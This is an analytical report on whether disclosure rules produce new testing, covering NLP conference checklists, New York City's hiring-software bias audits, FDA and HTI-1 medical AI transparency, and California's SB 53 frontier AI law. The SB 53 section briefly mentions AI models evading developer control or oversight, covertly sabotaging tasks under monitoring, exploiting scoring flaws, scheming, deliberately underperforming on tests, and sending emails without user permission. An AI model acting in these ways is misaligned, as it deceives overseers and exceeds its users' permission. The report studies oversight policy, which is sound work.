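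EMNLP 2025 made its papers' checklists public, and in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 3,214 of them. By 2025, NLP conferences were using a newer form that also covers ethics. In the main track, 15.5% of checklists contained contradictions. For instance, some authors answered that they had used no data or code and then that they had documented it. Authors who answered "no" were supposed to explain why, but about 45% of the explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. Length is a crude test, since a short explanation can be good. Jinnath and Zhao also did not systematically check whether the "yes" answers were true.

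Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tested a tool that compared checklist answers with the papers themselves. Before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, authors voluntarily submitted 234 papers to the assistant, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It asked for improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for every paper, so its feedback is a poor measure of how many answers were wrong. Of 52 authors who described problems with the tool, 20 called it inaccurate and 14 called it too strict.

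The authors' reactions are more useful. Thirty-five described changes they planned to make. Fourteen wanted to improve their justifications, six wanted to add details about experiments, data or computing, and at most two mentioned standard errors. In 40 cases, authors used the tool twice on the same paper, and in three of these they changed the error-bar answer from "no" to "yes". They may have retrained their models or just calculated error bars from existing results. Over half of the justifications that authors rewrote more than doubled in length. With the deadline so close, authors were more likely to add text than to run more experiments.

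An outsider can also repeat the experiment. In 2019, NeurIPS invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers, and they signed up for 173. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent does some of this during review. Authors state which command should reproduce each result, and the agent runs the code and reports discrepancies for them to fix. This produces new measurements, but the conference makes them to test results the authors already had.

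Researchers don't seem to have asked authors whether they ran experiments with extra random seeds because of a checklist. NeurIPS could look for signs of this in its 2019 data, because authors completed the form in both May and October. It could start with papers whose error-bar answer changed from "no" to "yes", although reviewers may have prompted some of those changes, since they often ask for more experiments.

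### The broader-impact statement

In 2020, NeurIPS also tried a much less structured requirement, under which authors had to write a statement on the ethical aspects and future social consequences of their work, positive and negative. According to the call for papers quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, the conference could reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

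*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) presents a dataset of all 1,898 statements and summarizes an earlier close reading of 300 of them. In these statements, researchers discussed effects on privacy, jobs and the environment, as well as technical qualities such as efficiency and robustness. They differed in how specific and certain they were, and some recommended ways to reduce harm. Researchers did not have to provide evidence, so they could write that a system might invade people's privacy, or make it more secure, without testing either claim.

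The conference gave little guidance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes research that found authors were confused about how reviewers would judge the statements and wanted examples to follow.

The requirement lasted one year. In 2021 the conference made the statement optional and narrowed it to negative effects (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation*). It also introduced a broader checklist and ethics guidelines. NeurIPS (2021) presented this as a way to consolidate the previous year's effort and help authors reflect on a wider range of issues. It did not call the statements a failure, but the confusion among authors was a good reason to ask narrower questions. The new guidelines asked, for example, whether a dataset might contain bias against people of a particular gender or race.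 An author could answer by analysing the data or from general knowledge.

Narrower questions are also easy to skip. The EMNLP 2025 form asks whether the paper discusses any potential risks, and 53% of main-track authors did not answer "yes". Some who did referred readers to a section that covered only technical limitations.

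## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor calculate specified numbers every year, and to publish the results. The law therefore requires measurement as well as documentation, whereas conference checklists let researchers answer "no" when asked whether they reported a result.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores résumés, when employers use them to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Before using such a tool, an employer must have a bias audit less than a year old and post a summary of it online. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.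 The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the nation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection revised its draft rules twice and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

### The impact ratio

The rules specify the formula that auditors must use:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

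If 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass a screening, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so under this law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

The auditor has to calculate the ratio for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. If a tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. In one of the city's examples, 3 of 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, for a ratio of 0.33. If one more of those women had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group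 that makes up less than 2% of the data, partly because such small numbers are unreliable.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not show whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. A program that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample, but it would be useless for finding good employees. The required audit also does not cover age or disability.

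A good ratio can hide a large gap even between the groups it covers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that employers set different cut-off scores for the same software.

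Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. A large employer's data can mask a smaller employer's result in the pooled figures.

| | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
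| Pooled | 540 of 1,100 | 530 of 1,100 | 0.98 |

Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither employer. Suppose one company has 900 male and 100 female applicants and passes half of each group, while another has 100 male and 900 female applicants and passes a tenth of each. Each company has a ratio of 1, but together they pass 46% of the men and 14% of the women, which gives a ratio of 0.30.

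Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on software from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some results, so the number of published reports overstates the number of separate tests.

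The rules allow test data when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so the resulting ratios, though new, did not measure how the tool treats people.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. If x applicants are in this position, and s of a group's n known applicants passed, the group's true selection rate lies between

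s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

The two extremes assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that either none or all of them passed. In the first example, with 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 53%. If the men's rate stays at 40%, the impact ratio could range from 0.50 to 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues used this method and found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

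Auditors did not always follow the formula. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if each group is compared with the most selected group. This was usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group.

### A search of 391 employers

Few employers have published an audit. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, written soon after the law took effect, the journalist Fleischer-Black could point to only five companies with public results. For *Null Compliance*, a more systematic search, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

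| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. The students could also have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

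A missing audit does not prove a violation, because the law covers a tool only if it can "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software to choose whom to interview. One gives the software's score 50% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 30%, while the other reverses those weights. Only the first needs an audit, but an applicant can't see the weights and has no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

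Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer without a visible audit may use no such software, or may have good reason to think its tool is exempt. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

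*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups had warned that the words "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers can properly declare themselves exempt if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. State legislators have proposed bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue both employers and software vendors.

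Other employers gave up the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether. This may protect applicants if a tool was biased, but nobody then measures whether it was, or whether the people who replaced it are fairer.

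### Audits that employers did not publish

Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These audits may well have been new testing, so counting only published audits could understate how much testing the law produced.

Publishing a low ratio is risky because federal regulators or rejected applicants could use it as evidence of discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine under the city's law at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), but a discrimination case can cost far more. Employers therefore have a reason to hide a bad audit or avoid commissioning an audit at all. Polinsky and Shavell predicted a similar effect for compulsory disclosure.

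The published results are consistent with some unfavourable results being hidden. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings are compatible because a report can contain dozens of ratios, so a few low ones can be spread across many reports. Still, the later finding shows that many employers and vendors were willing to publish an unfavourable ratio.

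### Which tests were new

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts working with the law. Some of the accounts suggest that clients were seeing the results for the first time, though the researchers do not report how many audits were a client's first test for bias. One auditor described clients who had not collected data on ethnicity or gender because it was sensitive, and who wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. Without that data, they could hardly have calculated an impact ratio before. Another auditor compared clients' reactions to "the stages of grief", with clients first suggesting that they must have supplied the wrong data.

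Employers with better records may already have known their ratios, because the city took the basic calculation from federal guidelines on employee selection and federal rules require employers to keep demographic records. Some could have reused an analysis their lawyers had commissioned years earlier. The comparison with the median score more likely required a new calculation. The city had first proposed using the average, and one auditor said the switch caused delays and extra work.

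The hardest part of an audit was often getting the data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the software vendor may hold the records, and some vendors were reluctant to release them. Auditors and clients sometimes guessed at missing information. Auditors often used applicants' names to infer their race or sex, which Groves and colleagues say the rules prohibit. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the country's population is. Using that assumption in an audit produces new numbers that poorly measure how the software treats men and women.

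The auditor also has some choice over which data to include. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an audit can leave out certain periods if it discloses the omission. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor denied doing so, but the remark shows that an auditor can get a favourable result by choosing the data, even when the formula is fixed.

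The law probably prompted some testing by companies it does not bind. Five of the 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found before their interviews came from software vendors, which don't have to commission audits but can use good results to attract customers.

The city requires yearly audits, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tool, failed to renew the audit, or posted a new one where the researchers did not look. Some follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report, so they added little or no new evidence about the tool.

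### The Comptroller's review

The city relied largely on complaints to find violations. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. That December, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

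The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same companies. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

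Employers must publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it in 86% of the audits. Supplying this date requires no test, so its absence may mean that employers thought they only had to publish the ratios, or that they expected nobody to check.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, though their firm sells these audits, so it would benefit if they did. In November 2026, WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the department, which now has more money and staff.

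It is still unclear how many employers have broken the law. The students found no audit for 253 (95%) of the 267 employers with openings in the city, but an unknown number of those 253 were exempt. To identify the violators, the department would have to learn which employers use such software and how much weight they give its scores. It could learn this from the promised interviews and demonstrations, but not from reviewing published audits, which covers only employers that have posted one.

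## Medical AI: device summaries and required model information

New York City gave employers an exact formula for testing their hiring software. American rules for medical AI are less specific about testing, but two of them come close to requiring a model card. The FDA publishes summaries of the AI medical devices it authorises. Since 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has also required vendors of certified medical-record software to describe the predictive tools they supply under 31 headings, some of which require test results. In October 2026 the government decided to drop that requirement.

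### What device summaries leave out

A company that wants to sell software for finding strokes on brain scans usually has to show the FDA that the software is about as safe and effective as a device already on the market. The company submits its test results, and the agency's reviewers can ask for more. If the FDA clears the software, it publishes a summary, usually written by the company, that needs to discuss the tests only briefly.

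In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, as *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* recounts. The principles, which are voluntary, include using separate data for training and testing and giving users clear information.

A 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* scored 1,012 of the summaries, for devices authorised up to December 2024, on whether they reported 17 characteristics of the model's development and performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, more than half gave no measure of performance, and most left out the source and size of the training data. Scores rose by 0.88 points after the 2021 principles (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only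 about 5% of the scale, and other changes over the same years, including in the kinds of device that companies submitted, may have contributed to it.

These scores are weak evidence about testing, because the FDA may have seen results that the public summaries omit. Suppose one company tests its stroke software separately on men and women and sends the FDA both results, while another calculates only overall accuracy. If both summaries state that the software "met its performance goals", the summaries get the same score. The 0.88-point rise could also come from companies publishing more of what they already sent to the agency.

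The FDA releases its reviewers' own assessments of new drugs, which let Zou and colleagues count trials that companies had never published. For most AI devices, outsiders get only the summary unless they request the file, and even then the agency may black out parts of it.

*Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* cites an earlier review of 692 devices, in which 46.1% of the summaries included detailed performance results and 3.6% included data on race or ethnicity. Companies normally have to show the FDA how well their software performs, so many of the missing performance results probably exist. The missing data on race or ethnicity is harder to interpret, because a company may have left it out of the summary or never collected it. Unlike the trial registry, the summaries have no option to state that the data was not collected.

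Researchers can partly address this problem by looking for tests elsewhere. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov and the medical literature for trials of 1,357 authorised AI devices, as reported by HealthDay (2026). Only 2.5% of the devices, or about 34, were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated just three of the devices for clinical effectiveness.

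This is better evidence that measurements are missing, since a company would find it hard to run a large trial without leaving a public record. But companies test many imaging tools on stored scans and seldom register those tests. The study therefore suggests that companies have tested few devices for whether they help patients, but it does not show how many they have tested for accuracy. The FDA can clear a device without a trial of its effect on patients' health, so companies have little reason to run one.

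### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, issued HTI-1. ONC runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is nominally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

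The rule covers tools that learn from data and support decisions, such as language models that draft clinical notes and alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It does not cover formulas such as body mass index. For each tool it supplies, the vendor must provide 31 "source attributes" that users in certain roles can open inside the record system. Vendors may mark 11 of the 31 as unavailable, according to the regulation as reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024).

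| What the vendor describes | Attributes | May be marked unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid and known risks | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and the patient details the model uses | 4 | 0 |
| Steps taken to make the output fair | 2 | 0 |
| How anyone tested the tool on outside data | 4 | 4 |
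| Measured performance | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring after installation | 4 | 2 |
| Schedule for updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |

Vendors can complete most of the 20 compulsory attributes from memory or from their files. The two exceptions, both under measured performance, are the tool's validity (how accurate its predictions are) and its fairness in test data from the same source as the training data. The regulation does not let vendors mark either as unavailable. A vendor that had never checked its tool for fairness would therefore have to do so or stop supplying the tool.

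Developers nearly always check a model's overall accuracy while building it, so the validity field mostly leads them to report results they already have. The fairness field is more likely to make them measure something new, because some vendors may have measured only an overall average, as developers on Hugging Face tended to do.

### How this differs from a duty to test

The regulation requires vendors to show users a test result. It doesn't require testing itself, but a vendor without a result effectively has to run a test. This is a stronger requirement than Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which only presupposes an evaluation.

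The regulation is much weaker than New York's formula because it does not define fairness. Suppose a sepsis alert catches 300 of the 400 white patients who develop sepsis and 240 of the 400 Black patients who do. It also gives false alarms for 10% of the patients without sepsis in each group. The vendor could report the equal false-alarm rates as its measure of fairness and leave out that the alert catches 75% of cases among white patients but only 60% among Black patients. The regulation also sets no minimum number of patients for the test.

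The rule also doesn't require anyone to check the figures before certifying the software. Vendors attest to a private certification body that they comply. ONC (2024) confirms in its guide to the rule that this certification has no test procedure and requires no testing. A vendor could lose its certificate for a false attestation, but only if someone noticed it.

The 11 optional attributes include the most useful results: the tool's validity and fairness in outside data and in the hospital's own data, and any studies of whether it reduced deaths or shortened hospital stays. A vendor without these results need only state that they are unavailable. It does not have to explain why, as a medical trial report that follows CONSORT-AI must. But a hospital learns more from an explicit "not available" than from a blank, and a vendor may not want its customers to see it many times on one page.

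A model can perform much worse on outside data than its developer reported. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis tool from Epic, the largest American vendor of hospital records systems, at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often the tool gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. A perfect tool would get 1 on this measure, and random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Under HTI-1, Epic would have to disclose its own result but could mark outside test results as unavailable if it had none.

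ONC had practical reasons for the distinction, but it means the compulsory tests are the easiest ones to run. A vendor already has its own test data, but it needs a hospital's cooperation to get outside data, and a new tool has no local results until a hospital installs it.

HTI-1 also requires vendors to analyse each tool's risks under eight headings, including validity, robustness, fairness and safety, and to publish a summary of how they manage those risks. As with the GDPR's impact assessments, vendors can do this analysis by running tests or just by discussing the risks in a meeting.

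These requirements apply only to tools that the record vendor supplies. If a hospital builds its own tool or buys one from another company, the record system must provide the 31 fields, but nobody has to fill them in. A vendor can also be certified without supplying any predictive tools.

### Whether anyone filled in or read the attributes

ONC expected the rule to change what people measured. In its 2024 guide, it predicted "more frequent and better documented evaluations" of how vendors and hospitals validate and monitor tools in local settings. No study appears to have examined what vendors wrote in the fields, or how many of the 11 optional fields they marked unavailable. Such a study would need the cooperation of hospitals or vendors because the fields are inside hospital software and, unlike the risk-management summaries, are not public.

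The agency has since concluded that the attributes did little. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposal to withdraw them, reports no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" an attribute, or that the rule had led anyone to remove a deficient tool or test a tool on local data.

This finding is weaker than it may seem, because the attributes had been available for less than a year and ONC did not cite a survey or analysis of usage logs. Vendors can produce such logs. The same proposal cites Epic figures showing that customers had used another certified feature to reconcile 66 million medications. ONC could have asked for similar counts of how often users opened the attributes.

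Low readership would also not show whether vendors ran more tests. A vendor that checks its sepsis alert for fairness in order to complete the field has made a new measurement even if no doctor opens the page, and it may then fix a problem it finds. But vendors that believe nobody reads the fields have little reason to do the work carefully.

Hospitals' own testing would be easier to study, because a 2023 survey provides a baseline from before the rule. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that about 65% of hospitals in the survey used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias. Researchers could ask the same questions about 2025 and 2026, and compare hospitals that rely on their record vendor's tools with those that mostly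 use other companies' tools. If testing increased only in the first group, that would suggest the attributes had some effect.

### The decision to drop them

ONC proposed the withdrawal in December 2025 as part of a larger deregulatory rule called HTI-5. Besides the lack of evidence that the attributes were useful, it cited complaints from vendors. They reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information, said the requirements were burdensome and slowed innovation, and objected that competitors without certified software did not have to meet them. ONC also acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to treat similar tools alike.

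Politics also played a part. President Trump had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety and told agencies to review the actions taken under it. ONC had proposed the attributes more than six months before the revoked order was issued, but it considered the aims of the attributes and the order similar.

The agency also withdrew its HTI-1 forecast that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone. The 2025 proposal states that these benefits "are not being realized". It supports this only by noting that no studies have shown the benefits, and a year is a short time to judge a ten-year forecast.

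The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) described the requirements as narrow but among the only federal transparency protections for healthcare AI. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, objected that health systems would have to develop their own ways to vet clinical tools. That could lead to more local testing, which is the most useful kind, but mainly at hospitals that can afford it. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test models on their own data. Hospitals that do test a tool will also find their results harder to interpret if they can't see how well it performed in the vendor's tests.

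ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that the agency had scaled its proposal back considerably. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, counted 14 removals and seven revisions. The final rule dropped the AI requirements. According to Nonalgorithmic's critical essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), it removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

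Most of the rule takes effect on December 27, 60 days after its publication on October 28, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Vendors might keep the descriptions they have already written, since deleting them saves little. They are more likely to stop updating the fairness figures, because they have to rerun the test each time they retrain a model. Hospitals can still demand these results in their contracts, but a large chain is more likely to get them than a small rural hospital.

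## California's frontier AI law: publishing the assessments a developer chose to make

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, each large AI developer writes its own plan for assessing its models, and the state can fine it for not following the plan. Unlike the federal rule on medical software, the law has no fixed list of test results to report. Whether it leads to new measurement therefore depends mostly on what developers choose to promise.

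The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its principles as "trust but verify". Lawmakers acknowledged in the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but objected that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. They were trying more to bring slower companies up to an existing practice than to create a new one.

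### Who must publish what

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Models trained with less computing fall outside the law, even if they are capable. A company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

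The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Many alignment evaluations concern the last of these. The law does not cover tests for bias or privacy.

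| Duty | Who owes it | Who can read the result | Does it require a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | All frontier developers | Anyone | No |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large ones | Anyone | Only what the framework promises |
| Summarise the risk assessments made under the framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large ones | Anyone | Only what the framework promises |
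| Summarise any assessment of risk from using models inside the company | Large ones | State officials | No specific test |
| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | All frontier developers | State officials | No |

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would break the law by reporting a test it never ran, but probably not by writing something vague but true. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause names only large developers.

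### Where a test becomes compulsory

SB 53 does not name any test. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerously capable, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. But the developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework, which can turn a promise to test into a legal duty.

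Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing, before every release, whether the model sabotages code it is asked to write. The developer must then run the test and summarise the result. A competitor that writes that it "may test for sabotage where appropriate" can skip the test and have no result to report. The competitor still needs some way to judge whether its model could evade control, since a framework with no assessment at all would probably not comply. But it could base that judgement on an argument, such as that the model is too weak to cause much harm, without running any new experiment.

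Before 2026, a company that broke a promise in its framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now it also risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and a breach is easier to prove when the promise is precise. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to a firm commitment. A developer can also withdraw a promise without the state's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

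The law also explicitly lets developers comply by putting the required information in a system card, so a company that already published a thorough card may have had to change very little. SB 53 is more likely to produce new tests at companies that had published little. It could also lead developers to repeat their tests more often, because the reporting duty covers substantially modified versions of a model as well as new models.

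Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves. Companies had previously published much less about the risks of models they used only internally, so this duty may have prompted new assessments. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because the summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Employees who work on these risks do have legal protection if they report violations to the Attorney General.

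### The vetoed bill and two later laws

California came close to requiring tests directly. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to assess, before using or releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm. Developers would still have chosen which tests to run, but their plans would have had to include some. They would also have had to keep records of the tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and to hire an independent auditor every year.

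After the veto, Newsom convened the working group whose report inspired SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, has since said Newsom should have signed the first one.

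New York and Illinois have followed SB 53's model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law sets a stricter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

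### System cards before and after

If SB 53 led developers to run new alignment evaluations, some might first appear in system cards from 2026. Anthropic published a card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, the day California enacted the law, and one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Google published safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and on Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. In their 2026 documents, both companies relied largely on kinds of tests they had already used.

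| Alignment evaluation | Developer | In the 2025 document | In the 2026 document |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI auditor looks for misbehaviour in simulated conversations | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the model can secretly sabotage a task under monitoring | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the model recognises that it is being tested | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
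| Whether the model can get around oversight unnoticed | Google | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the model understands its own situation and can use that knowledge | Google | Yes | Yes |

All six predate the law's entry into force. A 2025 card is an imperfect baseline because developers could anticipate the bill, but alignment testing also predates the bill. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming against its developers by December 2024, the month before Wiener introduced SB 53. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 also covered deception and deliberate underperformance on tests.

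The later cards did contain some new material. For example, Anthropic gave more attention to over-eager behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, such as sending emails without the user's permission. The law may have encouraged this, but developers also have more to test when a model can do more on a computer.

These comparisons cover only the law's first weeks, when most of the planning for the new models was already done. Cards from late 2026 would allow more time for an effect but be harder to interpret, because by then models had become stronger, the EU had its own duties for developers, and well-publicised incidents had given companies other reasons to look for misbehaviour. Developers that published no alignment evaluations in 2025 would make a more useful comparison, because a new test in one of their cards could not simply continue one they had already published.

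### How developers revise their promises

SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding, so a change to the framework can change which tests the developer has to run. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares individual commitments across the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. A change counts as material if it affects, for example, what the commitment covers, what triggers it or how firmly it binds the company. The paper then checks whether the developer's own announcement or changelog would tell a reader that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

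Developers had published an account of eight of the revisions Zhu traced. These revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified 140 of them, mentioned 134 vaguely and left out 118. Zhu's main figure counts the vague mentions as undisclosed:

(134 + 118) ÷ 392 = 64%.

The figure is 30% if a vague mention is enough, so it depends heavily on how specific an announcement should be. For instance, a developer might write in a changelog that safeguard requirements have changed without specifying which ones or whether they are now weaker.

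Some of the changes directly affect testing. In an early framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version had only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research used to include a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The company replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", which makes it harder to tell when a model has reached the threshold. Both changes predate SB 53.

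The share of undisclosed changes was 60% before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. Zhu draws no causal conclusion because these figures are based on three revisions before and five after. Zhu's results for each developer are a reason for even more caution.

| Developer | Undisclosed changes, revisions before 2026 | Undisclosed changes, revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
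| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 57% | None traced |
| Meta | None traced | 67% |
| Microsoft | None traced | 86% |
| Naver | None traced | 71% |
| All | 60% | 67% |

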